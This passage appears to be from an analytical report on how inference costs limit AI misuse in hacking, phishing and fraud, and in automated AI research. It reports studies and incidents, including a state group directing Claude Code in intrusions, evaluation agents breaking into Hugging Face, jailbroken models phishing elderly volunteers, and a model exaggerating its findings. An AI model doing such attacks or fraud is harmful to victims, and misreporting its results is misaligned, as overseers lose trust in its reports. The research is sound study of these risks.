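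The best Opus 4.6 run took about ten hours. Someone who had stolen the weights of such a model would therefore need suitable hardware for only a day or so per attempt, and limits on chip sales would hardly affect them.

### Is finding the flaw the expensive part?

The builders of The Last Ones put flaws in it, but an intruder facing well-maintained software may need a flaw that nobody has reported. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report what Anthropic spent finding such flaws. About 1,000 runs of Mythos Preview on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total. The most serious finding was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash the machine, and the runs produced several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video program, cost about $10,000 and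 also found several flaws.

The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If one run in 1,000 finds the flaw and a run costs $20, the cost per success is $20,000. Someone who would accept any of the several dozen findings pays only a few hundred dollars for each, though many may be useless for an attack.

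Turning a known flaw into a working attack may cost less. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic did this for a Linux flaw in under a day for less than $2,000. In a test with five attempts at each of 50 known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 181 of 250 attempts and Opus 4.6 in two. Mythos Preview succeeded about 90 times as often at five times the price per token, so if both models used the same number of tokens per attempt, each of its successes cost about one-eighteenth as much. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, and nobody outside Anthropic has repeated it.

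Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, disputes that finding flaws requires such a strong model. Anthropic had found a serious flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the section of code containing that flaw to eight small or cheap models, with some explanation. All eight recognised the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one model fully explained it. When Fort gave six of the models a corrected version of the FreeBSD code, most of them still reported a flaw in at least one of three runs, which suggests that they could not reliably tell faulty code from sound code.

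Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how models perform when they have to search more code. Five models each made eight attempts to find the same two flaws, first in the whole file and then in just the function that contained the flaw. With the whole file, none gave a complete and correct answer. On the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4 explained part of the problem in two of eight attempts with the whole file and in all eight with the function alone. For Opus 4.6, the numbers were zero and eight. Semgrep argues that Fort's prompts gave away too much. Semgrep and Fort's company both sell security tools, and their conclusions suit their products.

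Fort's *System Over Model* gives a more direct answer to the question about searching. He wrote a program that sends every file of an operating system's core to a cheap model. The model first describes the file, then looks for common kinds of flaw, and then reviews its own findings in several rounds. The program read about 35,000 FreeBSD files in ten hours. That scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the tests cost less than $100 in total. When given the whole file, the program also recognised the known FreeBSD flaw in most runs, while Semgrep's simpler prompts had mostly failed.

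The scan left hundreds of candidates, many of them false. Fort examined the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants, and several turned out to be real. FreeBSD's maintainer confirmed one, and the security team was still investigating another that was about 26 years old. Fort's total leaves out the cost of this review, so the hundredfold saving he claims over Anthropic covers only part of the work.

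Reading all the code is therefore cheap, and most of the expense seems to come from checking which findings are real. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten of 35,000 files contain a serious flaw, and a cheap model flags seven of them along with 1 per cent of the sound files. It reports about 357 files, of which only one in 51 has a real flaw. If an agent spends $50 testing each report, testing costs about $17,900 in total, close to Anthropic's bill for OpenBSD.

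Checking a suspected flaw is easier for an attacker than for the software's maintainers. The attacker can test it on a private copy and needs only one flaw that works. The maintainers have to judge every report and repair the software without breaking it. According to Help Net Security, Mythos Preview found 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, outside reviewers had examined 1,900 and confirmed about 91 per cent, although the ones they examined were probably among the best candidates. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports and made 97 repairs.

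### Does the side that spends more win?

Breunig compares security to the *proof of work* behind some cryptocurrencies, in which computers compete by guessing and each one's chance of winning is proportional to the number of guesses it makes. He argues that if models keep finding flaws as long as someone pays, defenders must spend more tokens looking for them than attackers do. The amount they must spend depends on what a flaw would be worth to an attacker.

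He relies on AISI's finding that performance on The Last Ones kept rising up to 100 million tokens, and says that no model given this budget showed diminishing returns. But a success rate that rises with the logarithm of the budget does show diminishing returns, since each equal gain takes more tokens than the last. The newer version of Mythos Preview also levelled off. The Last Ones tests whether an agent can break into a network, so it is poor evidence of how many unknown flaws a search will find.

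The programmer who writes as antirez objects that repeated runs of a model, unlike repeated guesses at a cryptocurrency puzzle, are not certain to succeed eventually. He argues that after enough runs, the model has tried every approach it is likely to try, and its intelligence becomes the limit. He says that weak models never really understand the OpenBSD flaw, however many tokens they use, and that when they seem to find it they are only matching familiar patterns. He had tried this with a model that explained the flaw correctly in Fort's test, so the disagreement may be partly about how much help the prompt gave. If antirez is right, early access to the best model matters more than a larger budget.

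The comparison also leaves out the fact that a repair removes a flaw for good. Suppose a program has one serious flaw, each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, and the defenders search first. After 1,000 runs, which cost about $20,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that they have missed it. An attacker who then spends $200,000 on 10,000 runs will almost certainly find the flaw if it is still there, so the attacker's overall chance of success is about 37 per cent. It would be 91 per cent if winning depended on each side's share of the spending. If the defenders did 3,000 runs first, the attacker's chance would be at most 5 per cent, however much the attacker spent.

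With 50 such flaws instead of one, the defenders' task is harder because the attacker needs only one. After 3,000 runs, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one flaw remains. After 6,000 runs, which cost $120,000, that chance falls to about 12 per cent. All this assumes that the defenders have an equally good model, get to use it first and repair what they find. If the attacker's model can detect a kind of flaw that the defenders' model can't, extra runs won't help the defenders remove it.

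Defenders can also share the expense. Willison (2026) highlights Breunig's point that money spent on securing an open-source program benefits everyone who uses it. Breunig accepts that wide use also makes a flaw in such a program worth more to attackers.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to makers of critical software before making it more widely available, which let them search for flaws first. Anthropic reported that after a month, its initial partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. But the open-source projects had received so few repairs by late May that the number of people available to make them may limit defenders more than the price of tokens. An attacker with a similar model could look for the flaws that haven't been fixed.

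### Intrusions outside the laboratory

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes works for the Chinese state, had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. At its busiest, the operation sent several requests a second. The model sometimes exaggerated what it had found or supplied passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

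Anthropic did not publish the operation's token use or cost. At Claude Opus 5.5's current price for cached input, three requests a second that each reread 50,000 tokens would cost about $108 an hour, not counting output. A state agency could easily afford that, and a small criminal group could afford it for a few days. The campaign shows that a few people can direct intrusions against many targets at once, but it is weak evidence about what a beginner could do, because experienced operators set it up and judged the results. It also suggests that heavy use gives a provider a chance to notice misuse, although Anthropic stopped the group only after some intrusions had succeeded.

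A later case involved much less human direction. Irregular mentions a swarm of agents that kept up an intrusion for several days. This was apparently the July 2026 attack in which agents from an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents took part. If each had used 100 million tokens at the cost of the Opus 4.6 run, the total would have been $56,000. Most individuals could not easily spend that much, but the total is high mainly because there were so many agents, and nobody has shown that the intrusion needed that many.

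## Fraud and persuasion: whether cheap models are enough

A model that writes to a stranger gets no feedback until the stranger replies, unlike an agent that breaks into a network. A cheap model should therefore be nearly as useful to a fraudster as an expensive one.

### What a contact costs and what it earns

A fraud is profitable if the share of people who fall for it exceeds the cost of contacting one person divided by the average loss per victim. For messages tailored to each recipient, the cost of contact used to be mostly the writer's time.

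In an invented example, each victim loses $500 and one recipient in 2,000 becomes a victim, so a million messages bring in $250,000.

| How the fraudster writes | Cost per contact | Cost of a million contacts | Result | Break-even response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | $2 | $2 million | $1.75 million loss | 1 in 250 |
| Cheap model | 5 cents | $50,000 | $200,000 profit | 1 in 10,000 |
| Model that reasons at length | $1 | $1 million | $750,000 loss | 1 in 500 |

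The cheap model makes the fraud profitable even though its messages work no better than handwritten ones. To make the same profit with the expensive model, the fraudster would need almost five times as many victims per million messages. Total inference cost matters here because nearly all of it is spent on messages to people who never respond.

A fraudster can avoid most of that waste by sending everyone a cheap first message and using an expensive model only for those who reply. If 5,000 people reply, spending $10 on each adds $50,000, as much as all the first messages cost. Long reasoning could then pay for itself if it persuades people who would otherwise have backed out.

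### Phishing experiments

Phishing messages trick people into opening a link or giving up information, and spear phishing tailors them to the recipient. Writing them with AI was already cheap in 2023, when *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* put the cost of 1,000 personalised emails at $10. But the quality was mediocre. In a test on 112 people in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30 to 44 per cent clicked the link in emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69 to 79 per cent for emails that people wrote using a set of expert rules.

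The gap had closed a year later, when Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested a tool that automated the whole process. An agent built on GPT-4o searched the web for each person, usually reading two to five sources, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the email. The team divided 101 volunteers, mostly from universities, into four groups. The click rate was 12 per cent for ordinary spam, 54 per cent for both an expert's email and the automated emails, and 56 per cent for automated emails that a person had checked. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same rates.

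Each automated email cost about four cents, while researching and writing one by hand took 34 minutes. Neither model was a reasoning model. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview was tried but not used for the emails the team sent.

With about 25 people per group, a result of 54 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 72 per cent. The volunteers had also told the researchers where they worked or studied, and they expected marketing emails, so click rates outside the study would probably be lower.

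Heiding and colleagues use these results in a simple model of the fraudster's income:

expected revenue per target = m × p × q

Here m is the money from a successful fraud, p the chance of a click and q the chance that a click leads to a payment. The calculation uses an industry estimate of $136 for m and, as a stand-in for q, the typical share of visitors who buy something on a legitimate website, 2.35 per cent. An automated email then brings in $1.73 on average and costs five cents, including a cent for delivery. The expert's email brings in as much, but half an hour's work at the average Russian wage costs $2.74, so it loses about a dollar.

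That comparison is unfair to the expert, who wrote one email for the whole group. The half hour of work costs 11 cents per person when divided among 25 people, and the expert also makes a profit. The automated tool is mainly better for large and varied audiences, for whom a single email would not work.

In the same economic model, expensive reasoning pays for itself only if it raises the click rate substantially. Each percentage point on the click rate is worth about three cents per email. If a fraudster spent 40 cents per email on AI instead of four, the click rate would have to rise from 54 to about 65 per cent to cover the extra cost.

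A much larger field experiment also found that personalisation is cheap and effective. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues took the email addresses of 7,700 people, searched the web for personal information about them and generated an email for each. The click rate for these emails was almost three times that for generic ones. *AI Goes Phishing*, by BIFOLD, one of the research institutes involved, gives the increase as a factor of 2.4 in one place and three in another. The security company Phishing Tackle reports a cost of roughly three cents per message.

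Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 people clicked at least once. Meta's models had the most success, with clicks on 8 of 91 emails, while none of the 33 emails from OpenAI's GPT got a click. These numbers are too small to rank the models, because at the overall rate of 4.5 per cent, a set of 33 emails would get no clicks about a fifth of the time.

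Personalisation seems to make phishing emails more effective when the details are right. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers to rate phishing emails that GPT-4o had written with four levels of information about their jobs. Each additional level raised the odds that people said they would click by 28 per cent, roughly doubling them from the lowest level to the highest. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants knew that the emails were simulated, and stated intentions may differ from real clicks. Still, longer reasoning can't supply accurate information about a colleague or a project, which has to come from outside the model.

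### What makes a model persuasive

Many frauds require a conversation rather than a single click. The best evidence on AI in conversation concerns politics. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The team, from AISI and several universities, measured how far people's agreement with a statement moved on a 100-point scale.

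| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | 2.3 |
| Best of at least 12 candidate replies, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Best of at least 12 candidate replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
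| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Model size thus mattered less than what its developer did after the first stage of training, and a one-line instruction had a larger effect than a tenfold increase in training compute. Personalisation helped much less than in the phishing experiments. Personal details can supply the believable pretext a phishing email needs, but someone who has agreed to discuss politics doesn't need a reason to keep reading.

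Llama-3.1-8B is an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. On its own, it moved opinions by about 6 points. When the best of at least 12 candidate replies was used at each turn, it moved them by about 9 points, at least as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a large commercial model.

Choosing among replies is a parallel form of inference scaling. Twelve replies of 300 tokens would cost about seven cents even at the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and much less from a model of this size. The team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change the person's mind, then used it to pick the replies. Someone with only the small model's weights would have neither that second model nor the conversations to train one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that small models can generate persuasive replies,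 but weaker evidence that a criminal could cheaply select them.

Frontier models have since become more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4o. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for hours, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers separately asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The model raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the fundraisers raised it by less than 7.

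The paper's main text doesn't give the models' reasoning settings, but the models replied in under a second. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, that leaves time for fewer than 100 tokens of reasoning before each reply, so the models probably did little or no reasoning.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they write. Their replies averaged 294 words, and the debaters' averaged 54. When the team made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, they no longer had an advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how persuasive it was. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

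A conversation with six 400-token replies, short messages from the other person and a 500-token instruction would cost about nine cents at the Opus price.

### Does longer reasoning persuade?

The experiments on people compared models, instructions and training, but did not vary how long a model reasoned before it replied. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) comes closer to testing this. It tested whether one AI model could change another's answer, and found that adding the persuader's thinking to its argument raised the success rate by 21 percentage points on average. But adding meaningless padding or repeated conclusions instead could work as well or better, so the listener seems to have responded largely to length rather than to the reasoning itself. People may react differently to padding than AI models do.

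It also isn't settled whether AI is more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pools earlier studies, found too little evidence to conclude that either is more persuasive overall. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the models' advantage shrank as people answered more questions, perhaps because they got used to the models' style. A fraudster who uses a model to write to the same person for weeks might see the advantage shrink in the same way.

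Even strong results on political or charitable persuasion are only partial evidence about fraud. The donation experiment is the closest match, since strangers used text to persuade people to give money. But the sum was at most £1 from a bonus the participants had just received, the cause was a real charity, and the participants had volunteered for a paid conversation. A fraudster has to get the attention of someone who may be suspicious, invent a false identity and ask for far more money. Effects on opinion also faded to less than 2 points after 5 to 10 months, but this matters less for fraud if the victim pays the same day.

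### Scams that last for weeks

The argument that fraud requires expensive agents is strongest for long frauds. In romance-baiting, criminals build a friendship or romance over weeks and then lead the victim to a fake cryptocurrency investment. An agent doing this has to remember earlier conversations, keep up a false life story and decide when to write.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested the trust-building stage on 22 volunteers, who exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days without knowing that one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Forty-six per cent agreed when the agent asked and 18 per cent when the human did. The test shows that an agent could sustain a relationship for a week. It doesn't show that the agent would beat a practised criminal, because the human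 partners were university staff with six hours of training and the two partners recommended different apps.

The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o mainly for summaries. Its memory was inexpensive. Each morning the software wrote a new prompt containing the persona, the day's plan, a summary of each earlier day and the last 20 messages.

If such an agent sends 100 messages a day, reading 5,000 tokens and writing 50 for each, it costs $2.10 a day at Opus prices without caching, or perhaps 30 cents with it. A two-month conversation would cost at most $126, while losses frequently reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

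Yet people inside these organisations told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for API access, which lets software call a model automatically. One worker handles dozens of conversations at once. Running 30 of them through a model at $2.10 each would cost $63 a day, which could well exceed what a syndicate spends on a captive worker. With caching or a cheaper model, the bill would fall below $10, and the workers might no longer be cheaper.

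More reasoning would raise the cost further. The experimental agent waited minutes before some replies to seem human, long enough to write 6,000 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens a second. Writing that much reasoning for every message would add $12 a day to the cost of the conversation, making it almost seven times as expensive. A syndicate might pay that for a rich victim near the end of a scam, but is unlikely to pay it for everyone who answers a first message.

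A live phone call leaves little time for long reasoning. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024), an automated caller built on GPT-4-Turbo telephoned 240 people playing employees of an invented company. It got sensitive information from 52 per cent of them, at a cost of $0.50 to $1.16 per success. Even among those given the strongest warnings, 33 per cent disclosed it. The team looked for a model that answered well and fast, because a slow reply would reveal that the caller was automated. If the caller can pause for two seconds, the model has time for about 200 tokens, so long reasoning would be a handicap in a call like this, whatever its price.

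Syndicates routinely use face-swapping software for short video calls that "verify" the person in the profile. Making a convincing face takes additional computation, but this is separate from reasoning about what to say.

In fraud, long inference is most likely to be worth its cost when an agent researches one valuable victim. Suppose an agent spends $100 studying a company's finance director before sending a false invoice for $100,000. A thorough search might reveal who approves payments and when a supplier usually sends its bills. The research covers its cost if it raises the chance of payment by 0.1 percentage points. So expensive agents may be worth buying for a few targets, even though ordinary fraud doesn't need them.

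### Accounts, delivery and laundering

Even when messages cost almost nothing to write, the price of identity documents and the need to get past spam filters limit fraud. Criminals in the scam compounds often pay $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind one social media or dating profile. If the platform closes the profile after 200 first messages, an $85 identity adds 43 cents to the cost of each, over ten times the price of an automated phishing email. Spam filters start to block email addresses that send too much, and Heiding and colleagues had to rewrite their spam email repeatedly before the email services they tested would accept it.

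Labour in the compounds is divided in a similar way. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff found victims and built their trust, which is scripted, text-based work that could be automated. The other 13 per cent managed the operation, ran the technology, extracted the money and laundered it. Gressel and colleagues report that syndicates leave the extraction to their most skilled people, because one mistake can waste weeks of work. The researchers expect people to keep doing this stage. A syndicate that automated all the conversations might therefore find far more willing victims than its senior staff could handle.

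### What the loss figures show

The costliest frauds often take time to carry out. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded losses of $8.6 billion to investment fraud in 2025, $3 billion to business email compromise, and $929 million to romance and similar confidence fraud.

That year's FBI figures were the first to count AI separately. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* lists 452,868 complaints for all online fraud, with losses of $17.7 billion, or about $39,000 per complaint. The average loss in complaints that mention AI is therefore close to the average for all online fraud. Both averages are far above the $136 in the phishing model, probably in part because people rarely report small losses.

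AI accounted for only $632 million of the investment losses, about 7 per cent. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* suggests that most victims can't recognise its role, and the FBI says the count may be too low. Interviews from inside the compounds support this, as all 34 people whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day. But the workers mostly used it to translate, polish drafts and suggest the next reply, pasting text in and out by hand. Each use takes only a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

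## Research automation and long-running agents: whether inference budgets bind harder

AI developers already use agents to help build their next models. To replace a research team, agents would have to keep producing good results on tasks that last days or weeks and are slow to check, so automated research may need many successes that are all expensive. A fraud business also needs many successes, but each takes only a few thousand tokens, and an intruder who wants one company's files can stop at the first success. If so, inference budgets should restrict automated research more than most misuse, and access to chips would largely decide who can automate research.

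### What a horizon of 16 hours means

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons, using more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR pays skilled contractors, who have about five years' experience on average, to complete them as fast as they can. Each model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human completion time. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

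METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's estimate of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Public measurements therefore stop at about two working days, and most research projects take longer.

Even two days may be too high. The contractors start each task without any background, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee, not by someone who knows the project. The tasks also have clear goals that software can score. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR assesses their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

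METR doesn't count a job as long if it splits easily into independent parts. It would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, or a search through ten million words of text, as many short tasks. By this definition, scanning an operating system for flaws file by file is also many short tasks, even if the total cost is high. METR's example of a long task is repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand. Using more agents will speed up the scan but may not help much with the repair.

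### Agents and wages

METR runs each model until its performance stops improving, and often well after, so the total cost of a test isn't a good guide to the cost of a success. Ord instead estimated costs from a chart that METR published with its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, dividing the cost of a task by the time a person would need for it. On this measure, a human software engineer costs about $120 an hour.

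| Model and task | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 at its cheapest | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 where its performance levels off | $13 |
| GPT-5 on 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 on two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 on 90-minute tasks | $350 |

An agent can thus be 300 times cheaper than a person on easy work and no cheaper at the limit of its ability. GPT-5 costs $240 on a two-hour task, the same as the engineer, and fails half the time. A success would cost $480 on average if attempts were independent. But on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest, so paying for more runs helps only with the tasks where results are mixed. Ord warns that the figures for OpenAI's models may be several times too high, because METR was apparently still estimating their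 prices.

Newer models look much cheaper on *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR. The agent has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code, but it can run the original and compare results. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and its best versions failed only one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. At $120 an hour, the engineer's work would cost $9,600 to $81,600, so the agent cost less than 3 per cent as much.

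Long-running tasks need far larger budgets than testers usually allow. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), many software benchmarks limit spending to about $1 to $10 per task. For MirrorCode, Epoch AI first allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs, and the benchmark's current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days. One run on a very large program cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. Opus 4.7 solved 56 per cent of the tasks, more than any other model at the time.

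If the toolkit's tokens cost 50 cents per million on average, the run used about 500 million tokens, or 0.7 to 6 million per hour of human work. That rate is close to the one AISI's power law gives with an exponent of 1, and well below AISI's rule of thumb that a week's work takes billions of tokens.

MirrorCode is a favourable case for agents, because the original program fully determines how the new one should behave. Models may also have seen some of the original code in training, although Epoch AI doubts that memorisation explains most of the results. The benchmark is good evidence that an agent can do weeks of skilled work cheaply when it can check each part as it goes, but a researcher has no finished original to check against.

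### Where people overtake agents

To compare agents and people at different budgets, METR writes s_A(x) for the score an agent reaches after spending x, and s_H(x) for the score a person reaches with the same money. Beyond the expenditure horizon, s_A(x) is the lower of the two. METR also defines the money an agent can save:

saving = the largest value, over all x, of [s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x]

Here s_H⁻¹ gives the cost of reaching a score with human work alone. In an invented example, people charge $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement, while an agent achieves 1 per cent for $500 but only 1.2 per cent for $3,000. The agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000, because people would also achieve 1.2 per cent for that money. But the saving is greatest at $500, where the agent has replaced $2,500 of human work, so a laboratory should stop the agent there and pay people for any further improvement.

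METR (2026) applied this to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave agents built on six models a record set in March 2026 as their starting point, and spent up to $10,000 on each run over five days. It estimated that a 1 per cent improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contestants and a model's assessment of past entries.

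The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found nothing that held up under repeated testing. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made the largest improvement, about 1.5 per cent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60 per cent of that gain and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". By comparison, METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 worth of work into the contest.

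The dollar figures depend heavily on what human progress costs. If a 1 per cent improvement costs people only $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs them $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The Decoder notes that METR tested none of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says gets similar results in 26 per cent fewer steps.

METR's interpretation follows *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares an agent to a robot that picks apples. Once the robot has picked all the apples it can reach, sending it back to the same tree yields few more, and people have to pick the rest. On this view, the inference budget limits an agent's research only at first. After that, the laboratory needs a better model or human ideas to make much more progress.

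### More hours, with feedback

*EdgeBench* (2026), a study by ByteDance's Seed research team, tested agents on 134 tasks in areas such as science, software, office work and formal mathematics. The tasks would take experts an estimated 57 hours each on average. Each of five models had three 12-hour trials per task. The agents could test their work at any time, and a separate judging program returned feedback when they submitted it. Including some longer trials, the agents worked for about 38,000 hours in total.

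Averaged over all tasks, the best score so far closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where t is the time spent, S_max the highest score the agent would eventually reach, t_mid the time it takes to reach half of that, and β a measure of how sharply the score rises. Suppose S_max is 60 points, t_mid is two hours and β is 0.7. The agent then scores 30 after two hours, 47 after 12 and 55 after 72. Both steps multiply the total time by six, but the second adds only about half as many points as the first. The same type of curve also fitted runs of up to 72 hours, though only two models did these, on 18 tasks.

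Results on single tasks were much less regular. Some scores stayed flat for hours and then jumped. A laboratory with hundreds of projects will get close to the average result and can estimate what another day of computation is worth, but someone with one project may pay for that day and get nothing. Large research programmes may therefore spend more on inference in total but take less financial risk per project than a person who needs one success.

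On EdgeBench, agents that continued with what they had learned did better than agents that started afresh. But in *When Agents Slow Down*, after the first few compactions, very long runs improved no faster than repeated fresh starts. The tasks and the feedback differed, so it is unclear which result would hold for a real research project. EdgeBench plots progress against hours, not dollars, so it doesn't show when an agent becomes more expensive than an expert.

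### Open problems at $300 each

In most of these tests, someone already knows that a good solution exists. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on questions nobody had answered. Bloom selected 68 problems for their interest and difficulty from 652 open problems on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets software check proofs. Epoch AI (2026) gives each model one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of work.

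GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent, solving two of the 68 problems. With a limit of $300 per problem, a full run costs at most $20,400, so each success cost no more than $10,200, the price of 85 hours of work at $120 an hour. That is cheap for a result that mathematicians had failed to find. But someone who cared about one particular problem would most likely have paid up to $300 without getting a solution, and could not have worked out from the average cost how much more to spend.

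By late October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions. Epoch AI counts every solution, including any that people found without AI, so the number doesn't show how much a larger budget would have helped. Epoch AI also said in its launch announcement that having to write the proof in Lean makes the task harder than just solving the problem. But laboratories rarely have a way to check results that is as cheap and reliable as Lean.

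### How many agents a laboratory can run

Willison reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 a day in late August. The MirrorCode runs give a rough idea of how much work that buys. The 19-day run cost $137 a day, and the 14-hour run cost $251, a rate of $430 a day. At those rates, $600 a day pays for between one and four agents running continuously.

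If a laboratory can spend B dollars a day on inference and each agent costs c dollars a day, it can run B/c agents at once. If each agent reasons twice as much per day, the laboratory can run half as many. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands. The table applies the two MirrorCode rates to different numbers of agents.

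| Agents running all year | At $137 a day each | At $430 a day each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1 million | $3 million |
| 700 | $35 million | $110 million |
| 30,000 | $1.5 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 300,000 | $15 billion | $47 billion |

These rough figures come from only two runs at public prices, and a developer that owns its chips pays less. By these figures, a thief with a stolen model and $1 million a year could keep 6 to 20 agents working, which might be plenty for an intrusion but not for competing with a company that has tens of thousands of them.

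The same prices put a rough upper limit on the number of chips needed. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the money spent on one agent would rent two to six advanced chips. If public prices cover the provider's costs, 30,000 agents would need at most about 57,000 to 180,000 chips for their reasoning.

### Experiments also need chips

An AI researcher has to test ideas by training models, which may take more chips than the reasoning does. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most of METR's NanoGPT runs. If all tokens were free, a laboratory could run only 1.4 times as many agents for the same money if experiments were 70 per cent of the cost, and 1.1 times as many if they were 90 per cent.

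METR gave each agent constant access to 32 chips. For 30,000 agents, that would be 960,000 chips, at least five times the number estimated for the agents' reasoning. METR thinks the agents ran many wasteful experiments, and human contestants mostly tested ideas on a single chip. But testing an idea in this contest takes unusually little compute, because each test takes less than two minutes. With the largest models, a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on training before it can tell whether a change helps.

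Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. They then ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. In a simplified form, their condition is

return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

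They estimate the first term at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 when AI capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to increase research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

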